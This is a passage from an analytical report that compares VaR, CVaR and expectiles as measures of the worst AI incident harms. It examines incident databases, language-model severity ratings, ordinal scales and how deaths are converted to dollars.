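VaR is elicitable but not coherent, so neither standard measure has both properties. Ziegel (2013) proved in *Coherence and elicitability* that expectiles are the only law-invariant risk measures (those that depend only on the loss distribution) with both properties. The mean is the expectile with τ = 1/2. Ziegel concluded that expectiles deserved more study, but left open whether a scoring rule could work for VaR and CVaR together.

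Fissler and Ziegel (2015), in *Higher order elicitability and Osband's principle*, proved that one can, under mild conditions. For a VaR forecast v and a positive CVaR forecast c at level p, one suitable penalty is

[v + max(L − v, 0)/(1 − p)]/c + ln c.

The expected value of the part in square brackets is the expression that Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula minimises. Its minimum is the true CVaR, reached when v is the true VaR. The expected penalty is then (true CVaR)/c + ln c, which is lowest when c equals the true CVaR.

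The rule compares pairs of forecasts and cannot rank the CVaR forecasts alone, as the table shows for the twenty incidents at a 90% level.

| VaR forecast | CVaR forecast | Expected penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 10 (correct) | 65 (correct) | 5.17 |
| 10 (correct) | 75 | 5.18 |
| 50 | 65 (correct) | 5.33 |

The forecaster in the last row has the right CVaR but scores worse than the forecaster in the middle row, who has the right VaR but the wrong CVaR.

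This result makes the case for expectiles much weaker, but doesn't eliminate it. Expectiles are still the only coherent, law-invariant measures for which forecasters can be ranked when each reports only a single number. But anyone who publishes a CVaR for AI incidents has to estimate a VaR to get it, and could easily publish both. Emmer and colleagues also report an argument by Acerbi and Székely that elicitability matters for comparing forecasting methods but not for testing whether one method's forecasts are acceptable. Any scoring rule also needs many outcomes to distinguish good forecasters from lucky ones, which is hard when severe incidents are rare.

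Other practical differences between expectiles and CVaR have also narrowed. Ziegel wrote that CVaR has no equivalent of quantile regression, a method for estimating how a quantile depends on other variables, because CVaR is not elicitable. *Expected Shortfall Regression via Optimization* (2026) gives a way to fit such regressions for CVaR, with low birth weights as an example. Kuzmenko and colleagues show that expectiles can also be minimised by linear programming, which was one of the attractions of CVaR.

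### Expectiles in a heavy tail

Under a power law with a tail index α above 1, CVaR is α/(α − 1) times VaR. The losses above a high severity e therefore exceed it by e/(α − 1) on average, and

E[max(L − e, 0)] ≈ P(L > e) × e/(α − 1).

When τ is close to 1, the expectile is far above almost all losses, so the average shortfall below it is approximately e. Putting both approximations into the balance condition gives

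P(L > e) ≈ (α − 1)(1 − τ).

The chance of exceeding the VaR at the same level is 1 − τ. When α is 1.5, half as many incidents exceed the expectile as exceed the VaR, so the expectile must be higher. Under a power law, making a severity k times as large multiplies the chance of exceeding it by k^(−α). As τ approaches 1, it follows that

expectile/VaR → (α − 1)^(−1/α).

The table gives this limit, along with exact values at a 99% level for a Pareto distribution with a smallest loss of $1 million.

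| α | Limit of expectile ÷ VaR | 99% VaR ($ million) | 99% expectile ($ million) | 99% CVaR ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.79 | 4.6 | 4.2 | 7.0 |
| 2 | 1 | 10 | 11 | 20 |
| 1.5 | 1.59 | 22 | 36 | 65 |
| 1.1 | 8.1 | 66 | 534 | 724 |

At very high levels, the expectile is below the VaR when α is above 2 and above it when α is below 2. The expectile is always below the CVaR at the same level, but it can exceed the VaR, as both the Pareto values and the twenty incidents show. Fernandes and colleagues are therefore wrong to state that expectiles are always below both measures, however heavy the tail.

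No finite expectile exists when the mean is infinite. If α is 1 or less, as in the published estimates for cyber losses, the average excess over any e is infinite, so no finite e can balance it. If α is between 1 and 2, the expectile is finite, but the expected weighted squared error is infinite for every forecast, so it cannot be used to rank forecasts. Gneiting describes a wider family of scoring rules for expectiles that replace the square with other convex functions. Some grow slowly enough to work in this range, but a forecaster would have to know to choose one.

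### Objections to expectiles

Expectiles are harder to understand than CVaR. CVaR is "the average loss in the worst 10% of incidents", while an expectile is "the amount at which the average surplus is nine times the average shortfall", and it is harder to say why the ratio should be nine. Tyralis and colleagues, who favour expectiles for predicting river flows, acknowledge that statisticians still argue about how to interpret them. Emmer and colleagues also find them less intuitive than VaR or CVaR.

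A more technical objection is that expectiles can show a benefit from diversification where none exists. Suppose two products use the same AI model. In 4% of years, a severe flaw costs each product $100 million. In another 16% of years, a milder flaw costs only the second product $100 million. The first product never has a loss in a year when the second does not, so combining them spreads no risk. The 95% measures are as follows (in millions of dollars):

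| | 95% expectile | 95% CVaR |
|---|---|---|
| First product | 44.2 | 80 |
| Second product | 82.6 | 100 |
| Sum of the two | 126.8 | 180 |
| Both products together | 99.1 | 180 |

The expectile falls by 22% when one company owns both products, while the CVaR correctly stays the same. Emmer and colleagues explain that expectiles add up when one loss is always a fixed multiple of the other, but may miss concentrations of risk when losses rise together less regularly. This is a serious drawback for AI, where products that share a model may fail together with different consequences.

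Expectiles also depend on the whole distribution. Raising the eighteen milder losses to $10 million each leaves the 90% CVaR unchanged but increases the 0.9 expectile from $34.6 million to $39.6 million. That may suit an insurer, which pays for small incidents as well as large ones. It is a disadvantage if the figure is meant to describe only the worst incidents, because errors in recording minor harms would change the result. Like CVaR, an expectile doesn't measure how often incidents occur. Adding twenty incidents with losses of $1 million each to the original data would reduce the expectile to $22.0 million.

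### Are expectiles easier to estimate?

Fernandes and colleagues argue that expectiles make better use of limited data because they use the size of every observation. The researchers compared expectiles, CVaR and VaR on cryptocurrency returns, which have heavy tails. At a nominal level of 1%, the prediction intervals for CVaR were 122% to 184% wider than those for expectiles, and the intervals for VaR were 11% to 51% wider.

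Part of this advantage probably comes from comparing the measures at the same level. In a normal distribution, the 99% expectile is roughly the 96% quantile, so it is less extreme than the 99% VaR or CVaR, and less extreme quantities are usually easier to estimate. In the example of twenty incidents, an error of $10 million in the largest loss changes the 90% CVaR by $5 million and the 0.9 expectile by only $3.2 million. But with a τ of 0.971, where the expectile equals the CVaR, the same error changes the expectile by $6.4 million, which is more than it changes the CVaR.

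The cryptocurrency results also come from long series of returns and a model of how volatility changes over time. Their standard errors rely on a finite variance, which a power law has only when α is above 2. The results are therefore weak evidence that an expectile would be more reliable for a short list of AI incidents with a heavier tail.

### Whether to replace CVaR

*Dual Representation of Expectile Based Expected Shortfall and Its Properties* (Drapeau and Tadese, 2019) studies a hybrid of the two measures, which averages the expectiles at all levels above a chosen one, just as CVaR averages the VaRs. The hybrid is coherent, and can be higher or lower than CVaR depending on the distribution. However, it shares one of the main faults of expectiles, which arises when losses rise together, and by Ziegel's theorem it lacks their main advantage, elicitability.

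Emmer and colleagues found too little evidence to justify replacing CVaR with expectiles in general, but thought expectiles worth considering for specific uses. Researchers have since found more uses for expectiles without overturning that judgement. *Expectiles as basis risk-optimal payment schemes in parametric insurance* (2025), for instance, applies them to policies that pay out according to a measured index, such as wind speed, instead of an assessed loss. The payment can be higher or lower than the actual loss, and an expectile is a natural way to balance the two errors.

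A CVaR published with its VaR is a better measure of the worst AI incidents than an expectile, because it describes the tail directly and does not give credit for diversification between products that fail together. An expectile is most useful as a supplement, for an insurer that wants to know how its average surplus compares with its average shortfall.

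## What do AI incident records say about the worst harms?

Calculating a CVaR or an expectile requires a list of incidents and the size of the harm from each one. Several public databases list AI incidents and describe what went wrong in some detail, but they contain very few figures for the size of the harm.

### How an incident gets into a database

The AI Incident Database is a public archive run by the Responsible AI Collaborative. Members of the public and subject experts submit reports, many of them news articles, and the Collaborative's staff review them. In March 2026 it held 5,499 reports on 1,366 incidents, according to Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues (2026) in *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems*. Nearly every entry has a title, a description, a date, the alleged deployer of the system, the harmed parties and the system itself. None of these core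 fields is for financial losses or deaths, though a reader may find either mentioned in the description.

Contributors can add further classifications but seldom do. In an older severity field, the AI Incident Database lists only 12 incidents as "moderate" and 6 as "severe". The "severe" category includes cases where a small number of people were "almost" killed, so it can contain both near misses and deaths.

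The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) finds AI incidents in the news. According to its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service processes over 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. The monitor then searches these groups for AI incidents and hazards (events that could lead to harm).

This method can pick up entries that have no severity to measure. The entry *AI-Powered Editing Tools Drive Surge in Insurance Fraud in the US* (OECD, 2026) describes a study in which 36% of US consumers were willing to alter images or documents for an insurance claim. The entry's summary doesn't mention any loss. *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (OECD, 2026) sorts the monitor's reports into 14 themes and tracks each theme's share of coverage, which shows what journalists are writing about but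 not how much harm occurred.

Another source is the AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies (AIAAIC) Repository. It includes controversies, which may involve no measurable loss.

The MIT AI Incident Tracker classifies incidents from the AI Incident Database instead of collecting its own, so the two are not independent evidence. The tracker had 1,498 incidents on 10 June 2026, and the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?* now gives the total as 1,600. It is the most useful of the four sources for studying the tail because the tracker rates the severity of every incident.

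### How the tracker rates severity

A language model assigns the ratings. *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) describes the original process. The model first summarised the reports on an incident and identified the harms. It then rated the severity of those harms in a separate request, without seeing the reports, because commentary in them had led to wrong ratings.

The June export covers ten kinds of harm: physical, infrastructure, property, financial, environmental, malicious content, differential treatment, civil rights, democracy and privacy. Each kind has three ratings, called pathways in the tracker. The direct rating is for harm the incident itself caused, the indirect rating is for secondary harm, and the inferred rating is for harm the model infers from the information about the incident. The export therefore has 44,940 ratings, 30 per incident, but only 1,498 incidents.

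MIT FutureTech, a research group, published criteria for five severity levels when it surveyed experts about future AI harms. The criteria draw on Mylius's work. Those for money and physical harm are the easiest to check:

| Rating | Financial loss | Physical harm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (negligible) | None, or under $10,000 | None, or minor injuries |
| 2 (minor) | $10,000 to $1 million | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths |
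| 3 (substantial) | $1 million to $100 million | 1 to 99 casualties |
| 4 (severe) | $100 million to $10 billion | Mass casualties, up to 1 million |
| 5 (catastrophic) | $100 billion or more | Over 1 million deaths, or a threat to humanity's existence |

The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker* now has 13 kinds of harm, having added psychological harm, epistemic harm and child sexual exploitation. It leaves out diffuse harms that build up over many events, such as job losses. Its rating scale has no level for a loss between $10 billion and $100 billion, and a rating of 1 can still mean either a small loss or none at all.

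The ratings are rough. Mylius estimated from spot checks that about 20% of incidents had a severity rating one or two points away from a human's. MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) reports a later pilot in which two experts independently rated ten incidents for all ten kinds of harm. Their agreement was 0.31, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, a score that researchers usually call "fair". Several language models agreed with the experts' eventual consensus at least as well as the experts had agreed with each other, though that is a low standard. Most of the ratings were probably 1, meaning negligible harm, in which case the agreement score depends mainly on the few harms that weren't negligible, which are the ones that matter for a tail estimate.

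### How few incidents are in the worst 1%

Giudici, Sarabia and Vei (2026), in *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids*, analysed the June export. For direct financial harm, 1,166 of the 1,498 incidents were rated 1, only 10 were rated 5, and the other 322 were rated 0, 2, 3 or 4.

The worst 1% of 1,498 incidents is about 15 incidents, made up of the ten rated 5 and about five from the next rating down. The ratings don't show which of the ten was worst, or by how much.

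The worst 1% of the 1,498 incidents is about 15 incidents, and even that may overstate how many can be used to study the worst financial losses. Most of the 1,498 are in the list because of some other kind of harm, and had little or no direct financial effect. An insurer that only wants to know how bad financial losses get would leave these out. At most 332 incidents have a rating above 1, and the worst 1% of those is about three incidents, all from the same top category.

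If the model wrongly gave a 5 to just seven of the 1,498 incidents, or about one in 200, most of the ten incidents rated 5 would be mistakes. Some of them probably are, because by the published criteria the ten would have cost at least $1 trillion between them, far more than any loss that courts or insurers have linked to AI. The fall in market value during a "flash crash", one of the cases in the AI Incident Database that Krawczyk and colleagues mention, is a poor basis for a 5. Prices tend to recover quickly, so the fall greatly overstates the loss. The tracker may also have used different criteria from the published ones, since the export includes ratings of 0 and the published scale starts at 1.

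Financial harm looks worse on the inferred pathway, where the model fills in what the reports leave out. Giudici and colleagues calculate a score for how far ratings lean towards the severe end. For financial harm it is 0.31 on the direct pathway and 0.37 on the inferred one, the highest inferred score of any kind of harm.

Other kinds of harm have even less of a tail. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker* reports only one incident with a direct environmental rating above 1. Giudici and colleagues nevertheless rank environmental harm first on their main indices and suggest it may warrant closer examination. Those indices measure how unevenly incidents are spread across the ratings, so they are high when nearly every incident has the same rating. Environmental harm scores 0.461 on one of them, and it would score 0.462 if every incident were rated 1 on all three pathways. Giudici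 and colleagues caution that a high value does not mean greater severity, and here it mostly reflects the absence of severe cases.

### Deepfakes in the databases, copyright in the courts

The databases and the courts also record different kinds of harm. Romanosky and Robinson of RAND, a US research organisation, compared the two in *The Insurability of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Hinton (2026), in *RAND Read The Filings. Most Carriers Are Silent On AI Losses*, reports their counts:

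| Record | Total | Most common type | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generative AI incidents in the AI Incident Database | 713 | Misinformation and deepfakes | 599 | 84% |
| Generative AI lawsuits in the Database of AI Litigation | 249 | Intellectual property or improper training | 150 | 60% |

A tail estimated from the incidents would mostly describe fake videos and false claims, and one from the lawsuits would mostly describe disputes over how developers obtained their training data. Neither is much use for estimating the harm from an AI agent that deletes a company's records. Combining the lists wouldn't help, because the result would depend on how many cases of each type people happened to collect. RAND also cautions that many entries in the incident databases are unconfirmed.

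Lawsuits at least produce dollar figures when they end. Reuters' *Growing AI liability risks outpace policyholders' ability to address them* (2025) gives the median damages in settled AI lawsuits as $4 million. That figure covers only cases that someone thought worth suing over and then settled, so it is not the median for AI incidents in general.

The mix of incidents is also changing. TechRound reports that 179 of the 346 incidents logged in the AI Incident Database in 2025 were deepfakes. The MIT AI Risk Initiative finds that fraud, scams and targeted manipulation made up a growing share of incidents between 2021 and 2025, while the share due to a lack of capability or robustness fell. Pooling all years gives a larger sample, but the older incidents increasingly differ in kind from recent ones.

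### Some of the largest known losses

Another approach is to ignore the ratings and look for severe cases with a known sum of money or death toll. The table lists seven. EconoFact's *Can Companies Insure Against AI’s Growing Risks?* (2026) describes the copyright settlement, the Tesla verdict and the death of Adam Raine. Reuters describes the robot accident and the deepfake fraud, and Trout and colleagues describe the claim against Google. The air crash is an early entry in the AI Incident Database.

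| Case | Harm | Source of the figure | How far AI was the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic copyright case, 2025 | $1.5 billion | Settlement | Anthropic used pirated books to train its models. The models' behaviour did not cause the loss. |
| Tesla Autopilot crash, 2025 verdict | Over $240 million, for a fatal crash | Jury award | The jury found Tesla partly responsible. |
| Google's AI search results, 2025 | Tens of millions of dollars in lost contracts | Allegation in a lawsuit | The AI allegedly made up claims that drove customers away. |
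| Deepfake fraud | Millions of dollars | News report | Criminals used AI to trick an executive into sending money. |
| Boeing 737 MAX crash, 2018 | 189 deaths | Official death toll | Automated flight-control software acted on faulty sensor data. It was not AI in the modern sense. |
| Industrial robot accident | 1 death | News report | The robot mistook a worker for an object. |
| Death of Adam Raine, 2025 | 1 death | Lawsuit | His parents allege that ChatGPT's design contributed to his suicide. |

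Only the first two cases have fairly precise dollar figures, and those figures measure different things. A settlement is the amount the two sides agreed on to avoid a trial. A jury award can include punitive damages, which punish the defendant rather than compensate for the victims' losses, and these made up most of the Tesla award.

The largest loss also depends on how much of a role AI must have played. If the list includes harms from the development of AI, the largest is $1.5 billion. If it includes only harms from the behaviour of an AI system, the largest is about $240 million. If the system's behaviour must be the main and undisputed cause, the robot accident might be the only case left. The largest death toll depends just as much on the definition. The air crash is by far the deadliest case in the table, and it counts only because the database includes automated systems that many people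 wouldn't call AI.

It is also unclear what counts as one incident. The Anthropic settlement covered roughly 500,000 books at about $3,000 each. It is the largest loss in the table if counted as one incident, but counting each book separately would add 500,000 losses that the published criteria rate as negligible, far outnumbering all other entries in the databases. An insurer would probably treat it as one incident, because Anthropic faced one lawsuit and one bill.

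### Are the worst incidents getting worse?

Trout and colleagues base their claim that the largest losses are growing on a similar list of cases. They cite the Air Canada chatbot in 2022 and the claim against Google in 2025, and they expect still larger losses in 2026, including lawsuits over deaths that could each settle for millions or tens of millions of dollars. But the solar company says it lost tens of millions in 2025, so these cases would not clearly set a record in dollars.

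The list's starting point also matters. Starting with a chatbot in 2022 is reasonable for frontier AI, which is what Trout and colleagues are interested in, but the record of AI incidents in general already included an air crash that killed 189 people in 2018. We also can't tell from a sequence of prominent cases whether severity has changed or whether journalists and lawyers have started noticing different things.

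They have more data on how often incidents happen. Their incident index averages four series:

- generative AI incidents in the AI Incident Database
- content reports and moderation actions at OpenAI
- account bans and child-safety reports at Anthropic
- lawsuits over generative AI

The usage index averages five series, including the number of people using ChatGPT and Gemini, the volume of text that models process, and companies' spending on AI models, which counts twice. Each series is measured relative to 2023 where data for that year exist. By 2025, the incident index had reached 3.77 and the usage index 19.26. Dividing the first by the second gives 0.196, so incidents per unit of usage fell by about 80%.

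Trout and colleagues then recalculated the ratio with one or two series left out, and it fell in 44 of 45 versions. With one series left out, it ended between 11% and 31% of its 2023 level. The exception left out both the AI Incident Database and the lawsuits, so only the companies' own figures remained. In that version, the incident index rose to about 146 times its starting value, largely because the companies have so little data for 2023.

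Comparing individual series gives a wide range of results:

| Incident measure | Usage measure | Period | Ratio at the end, as a share of the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Companies' spending on AI models | 2023–2025 | 8.7% |
| Lawsuits | Companies' spending on AI models | 2023–2025 | 12.1% |
| OpenAI moderation actions and reports | ChatGPT messages | 2024–2025 | 87.5% |

Only in the last row do both figures come from the same company. The ratio falls much less there, though over one year instead of two. Moderation actions grew 5.1 times while messages grew 5.8 times. Better detection could have inflated the number of actions, so the true rate of harm may have fallen faster. In the other rows, the incident counts depend on press coverage and on people's willingness to sue, neither of which necessarily grows as fast as usage. Trout and colleagues suspect that media reports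 miss a growing share of incidents, which would make the ratio fall even if AI were no safer.

The trend also depends on the choice of denominator. *AI incidents analysis and trends* (2026), a presentation on the OECD's monitor, finds that the number of incidents is rising but is stable relative to all the AI-related events the monitor detects. Both findings can be true, since usage can grow much faster than news about AI.

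None of the series in the incident index measures the size of a loss. A banned account may represent a harm that never happened, and a lawsuit counts the same whether it seeks $10,000 or $10 billion. Even a reliable fall in incidents per unit of usage would therefore not show whether the severity distribution had changed. The MIT AI Risk Initiative does consider severity, and finds that the number of moderate- or high-severity incidents in several categories almost doubled from 2023 to 2024. But that number could have risen because there were more incidents of every severity.

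### No published estimate of the tail

No one appears to have published a tail index for AI incident losses or fitted a heavy-tailed distribution to them. This includes losses from automated vehicle crashes, which are recorded more systematically because US companies have to report certain crashes to the road safety regulator. Those reports put injuries into broad categories and do not give a dollar loss for each crash. They also cover only one kind of AI, and a single car crash can kill only a limited number of people, so a tail fitted to them would reveal little about failures that spread through software.

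Trout and colleagues write that losses from AI agents "could become heavy-tailed" if little is done to control the worst risks, but they do not estimate how heavy the tail would be. The nearest published figures are the cyber estimates that Chen and Wang collected, but AI incident records are too sparse to show whether AI losses have a similar tail.

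## Can AI harms be put on a scale that these measures accept?

CVaR and expectiles average severities, which works for dollars but usually not for ratings such as "minor" and "severe". Such ratings are ordinal, meaning they rank incidents but don't measure how much worse one level is than the next. The MIT tracker uses ratings of this kind, and Giudici and colleagues warn that its labels do not justify treating the levels as equally spaced.

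### How the steps can reverse a ranking

Suppose two kinds of harm, A and B, have 100 incidents each. Of A's ten worst incidents, eight are rated 3 and two are rated 5, while B's ten worst are all rated 4. The 90% CVaR is the average of the ten worst, but someone must first decide what number each rating stands for.

| Values of ratings 1 to 5 | 90% CVaR of A | 90% CVaR of B | Worse kind of harm |
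|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 3.4 | 4.0 | B |
| 1, 10, 100, 1,000, 10,000 | 2,080 | 1,000 | A |

The incidents and their ratings are the same in both rows. If each level is a fixed multiple of the one below, A becomes worse than B when that multiple exceeds four. The expectile ranking also depends on the spacing between levels. Suppose the other 90 incidents of each kind are all rated 1. The 0.9 expectile is then 2.2 for A and 2.5 for B with equal steps, but about 1,560 for A and 500 for B with tenfold steps.

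Quantiles don't reverse in this way. The 95% VaR is a rating of 3 for A and 4 for B. With tenfold steps it becomes 100 for A and 1,000 for B, which are the same two ratings relabelled. Any rescaling that keeps the ratings in order leaves a quantile at the same rating, so ratings alone are enough for a VaR. The choice of confidence level can still change which is higher, since the 99% VaR is 5 for A and 4 for B.

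In MIT FutureTech's criteria, the boundaries between financial ratings are $10,000, $1 million and $100 million, each 100 times the last, so a rating behaves like the logarithm of a loss. A $5 billion loss is a thousand times a $5 million loss, but its rating is only one point higher. A logarithmic scale hides a heavy tail, because the logarithm of a Pareto loss has an exponential distribution, which is thin-tailed.

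### Scores designed for ordered ratings

Some proposed scores use only the order of the levels. *AI Harmonics* (Vei, Giudici and colleagues, 2025) describes one from cyber security, the Criticality Index, and proposes another, AIH. Both depend on the mean rank, the average position of the incidents on a scale from 1 (mildest) to M.

To calculate the Criticality Index, take the share of incidents at or above each level, add up these shares, subtract 1 and divide by M − 1. The shares add up to the mean rank, so

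Criticality Index = (mean rank − 1)/(M − 1).

The index is 0 if every incident is at the mildest level and 1 if every incident is at the most severe. (Taking the share at or below each level would give mild harms the highest scores, and would not match the published values.)

AIH is the area under a curve. For each level k, the curve plots k/M against the share of incidents at or below that level. Each level adds a strip to the area, with a width equal to its share of incidents and an average height of (k − ½)/M. Adding up the strips gives

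AIH = (mean rank − ½)/M.

AIH uses a mean rank, which is the average after numbering the levels 1, 2, 3 and so on. This treats the steps between levels as equal, although Vei and colleagues say that AIH doesn't assume numerical distances between them. If the other 90 incidents of each kind are rated 1, AIH is 0.148 for A and 0.160 for B. B would score higher even if each level were a million times worse than the one below.

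Vei and colleagues applied AIH to 816 expert annotations of incidents from the AIAAIC Repository. What they ranked by severity was the group harmed, not the size of the harm. Artists and content creators were at the bottom of nine groups, workers were fifth, and government and the general public were at the top. An incident that killed a worker would therefore rank below one that briefly misled the public. They describe this order as illustrative, and also calculated the lowest and highest scores that any order of the groups could produce:

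| Kind of harm | AIH | Lowest possible | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political and economic | 0.85 | 0.13 | 0.86 |
| Physical | 0.73 | 0.13 | 0.86 |
| Psychological | 0.73 | 0.19 | 0.80 |
| Autonomy | 0.53 | 0.19 | 0.80 |
| Financial and business | 0.51 | 0.35 | 0.67 |

Political and economic harm ranks first largely because the groups it most often affects are near the top of the chosen order. The ranking of harms hardly changed when Vei and colleagues swapped up to five pairs of neighbouring groups in that order, but this is a mild test, since reversing the whole order would take 36 such swaps.

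### Concentration is not severity

Giudici and colleagues calculated AIH for the MIT tracker, whose ratings do describe the size of the harm. They also calculated two indices based on Lorenz zonoids. A Lorenz curve shows how unequally something like income is distributed, and a zonoid extends this to several quantities at once. Here, the quantities are the numbers of incidents at each severity level on the tracker's direct, indirect and inferred pathways.

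The main zonoid index adds up the differences in incident counts between every pair of severity levels, so it measures concentration at any level. With a single pathway, 90 incidents rated 1 and ten rated 4 would score 0.76. Because the index doesn't depend on the order of the levels, 90 rated 1 and ten rated 2 would score the same, as would 90 rated 5 and ten rated 1.

| Kind of harm | Direct AIH | Average direct rating | AIH rank (of 10) | Main zonoid index | Zonoid rank (of 10) |
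|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious content | 0.359 | 1.65 | 1 | 0.359 | 10 |
| Civil rights | 0.316 | 1.40 | 2 | 0.370 | 9 |
| Financial | 0.306 | 1.34 | 4 | 0.391 | 6 |
| Physical | 0.273 | 1.14 | 7 | 0.438 | 4 |
| Environmental | 0.250 | 1.00 | 10 | 0.461 | 1 |

The two rankings are almost exact opposites. Malicious content ranks first on direct AIH and last on both zonoid indices. A simple explanation is that most incidents are rated 1 for most kinds of harm, so when more incidents have higher ratings, the average rises and the concentration falls. Giudici and colleagues instead attribute the reversal to AIH treating each pathway separately while the zonoid indices combine them. That can't be the main reason, because malicious content also ranks first on indirect AIH and second on inferred AIH.

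Neither score measures the worst harms. AIH averages all incidents, so a kind of harm with many moderate cases can score higher than one with a few catastrophes. Counting the incidents at or above a chosen rating would be more informative, and it requires no assumption about the size of the steps between ratings.

### Turning ratings into dollars

Another approach is to replace each rating with its range of dollar losses. If the ratings in the example are for financial harm, the ten worst incidents of B each cost between $100 million and $10 billion, so the CVaR of B is also in that range. The ten worst incidents of A include two losses of at least $100 billion, so the CVaR of A is at least $20 billion. These ranges show that A is worse, but the upper bound on the CVaR of B is still a hundred times the lower bound.

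Using one typical value per band gives a precise answer, but the result depends heavily on how the analyst chooses that value. For losses between $100 million and $10 billion, the options include:

| Rule | Value for a rating of 4 |
|---|---|
| Halfway between the two ends | $5.05 billion |
| Halfway on a logarithmic scale | $1 billion |
| Average under a power law with α = 1 | $465 million |
| Average under a power law with α = 1.5 | $270 million |

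The lower values are more likely, because even a heavy-tailed distribution has many more losses near the bottom of a band than near the top. Using the midpoint, as is usual, could therefore overstate the CVaR of B by a factor of more than ten.

The top band is a bigger problem because it has no upper end. If even one incident in the tail is rated 5, CVaR and expectiles have a lower limit but no upper limit. Taken at face value, the tracker's ten 5s among the worst 15 incidents for direct financial harm give a 99% CVaR of at least $67 billion. If losses above $100 billion followed a power law, the ten incidents alone would bring the CVaR to about $200 billion with an α of 1.5, or $730 billion with an α of 1.1. These estimates are unrealistic, but they show how much depends on an assumption about losses that nobody has recorded. It would be better to look up or estimate the actual loss for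 every incident in the top band, which is manageable with only ten.

### What a death is worth

Dollar bands work only for financial harm. Combining financial harm with deaths requires an exchange rate, and anyone who pools the tracker's ratings across kinds of harm implicitly adopts one. For a rating of 3, NIST's *Global perspective AI incident management risks responses and gaps* pairs 1 to 99 deaths with losses of $1 million to $100 million, or about $1 million per death. For a rating of 4, MIT FutureTech pairs up to a million deaths with losses of up to $10 billion, or $10,000 per death at the upper end. The implied value of a death is therefore about a hundred times lower in the larger disaster, which is presumably unintended. The criteria are for rating each kind of harm separately and are unsuitable for adding them up.

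The severity field in the AI Incident Database groups different kinds of harm under one rating. Its "severe" category includes both a few deaths and regional or national financial disruption.

Economists have a more careful method, the value of a statistical life, which is based on what people will pay to reduce a small risk of death. If 100,000 people would each pay $100 to remove a 1-in-100,000 risk, they would together pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. US government agencies use values of roughly that size.

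The dollar value assigned to a death can change which incident is the worst on record. At $10 million per death, the 189 deaths in the Boeing 737 MAX crash come to $1.89 billion, more than Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement. At $1 million per death, they come to $189 million, less than the Tesla verdict. The crash ranks above the settlement if each death is valued at more than about $8 million.

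The method also counts deaths in poor countries for less when it uses values based on local incomes, because poorer people can pay less to reduce a risk. It suits small risks spread over many people better than catastrophes. A disaster that killed a million people could destroy institutions and whole communities, which might make it much worse than a million separate deaths.

### How far raters agree

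Any conversion to numbers also carries over the raters' mistakes. In the pilot by the MIT AI Risk Initiative, two experts had an agreement score of 0.56 on which risk level of the EU AI Act applied, but only 0.31 on severity. The score also treats the steps between ratings as equal, because it penalises disagreements by the square of the distance between ratings. A 1 against a 4 therefore counts nine times as much as a 1 against a 2.

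Raters seem to agree more about what happened than about how bad it was. For *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) asked people to judge whether incidents matched a precise question. Their average agreement was 0.56 on a question about injuries from autonomous vehicles and 0.68 on one about chatbots. The comparison is rough because the scores use different formulas and all the samples were small.

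*Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) reports that clearer definitions and examples reduced the variation between annotators but did not eliminate it, partly because annotators bring their own cultural and personal experience. Better instructions also can't supply facts that are often missing, such as how many people an incident harmed. With intangible harms, it can be hard to know whether any harm occurred. The paper gives no figure for agreement on severity, so the MIT pilot of ten incidents is better evidence of how much annotators disagree.

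High agreement among raters would not be enough to show that a scale works. *Rating the Raters* (2026) tested language models as raters on scales such as insult, respect and violence. The models agreed closely on most of the scales, with an agreement score of 0.758 for violence, even though some scales had levels out of order. Language models can also cluster their ratings in a narrow band, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative. If a model did not use the highest ratings, the tail would look thinner than it is.

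How much a rating error changes the CVaR depends on the steps between ratings. Suppose one of the ten worst incidents of B should have been rated 5 instead of 4. Correcting it raises the CVaR from 4.0 to 4.1 with equal steps and from 1,000 to 1,900 with tenfold steps. With hundredfold steps, which are closer to the financial criteria, the CVaR becomes almost eleven times as large. The estimate looks stable with equal steps only because of the assumption that the most severe incidents are not much worse than the rest.

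### Separate figures for each kind of harm

One way to avoid setting an exchange rate between harms is to calculate a separate CVaR for each kind, for example one in dollars and one in deaths. Mengesha and colleagues count each harm in its own unit, such as the number of conversations in which a chatbot encourages self-harm or fails to discourage it.

This doesn't always make severity easier to measure. A language model found 12 matching entries for 2025 in the AI Incident Database and estimated that they covered between 10,014 and 110,025 such conversations. Almost all of these came from two entries that describe patterns of behaviour rather than single events. A CVaR for these 12 entries would depend almost entirely on how many conversations the model assigned to those two.

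For harms that people can count reliably, separate figures still allow a partial comparison. Suppose the 90% CVaR is $50 million for financial losses and three deaths for fatalities, both calculated over the same list of incidents. At $10 million per death, the second figure converts to $30 million. CVaR is subadditive, so the combined CVaR is at most $80 million. It is at least $50 million, because adding deaths never makes an incident less severe. The combined figure is near the top of this range if the same incidents cause the worst harms of both kinds. Readers who prefer another value per death can calculate their own range, which they couldn't do from the combined figure alone.

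### Multivariate expectiles

Maume-Deschamps, Rullière and Said (2016), in *Multivariate Extensions of Expectiles Risk Measures*, offer a more ambitious method. A multivariate expectile is a list of figures, one for each kind of loss, calculated together. For an incident with a list of harms X, it is the list x that minimises

τ × E[‖(X − x)₊‖²] + (1 − τ) × E[‖(x − X)₊‖²].

Here (X − x)₊ is the list of amounts by which the harms exceed x, with zeros for harms that don't, and (x − X)₊ is the list of shortfalls. The double bars stand for the length of a list, which can be defined in different ways. With the ordinary definition, the squared length is the sum of the squared entries. The minimisation then splits into a separate problem for each kind of harm, and the solution is the list of their individual expectiles.

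Other definitions take account of whether different harms tend to be large in the same incidents. In the version that Maume-Deschamps and colleagues study most closely, the balance condition for harm k is

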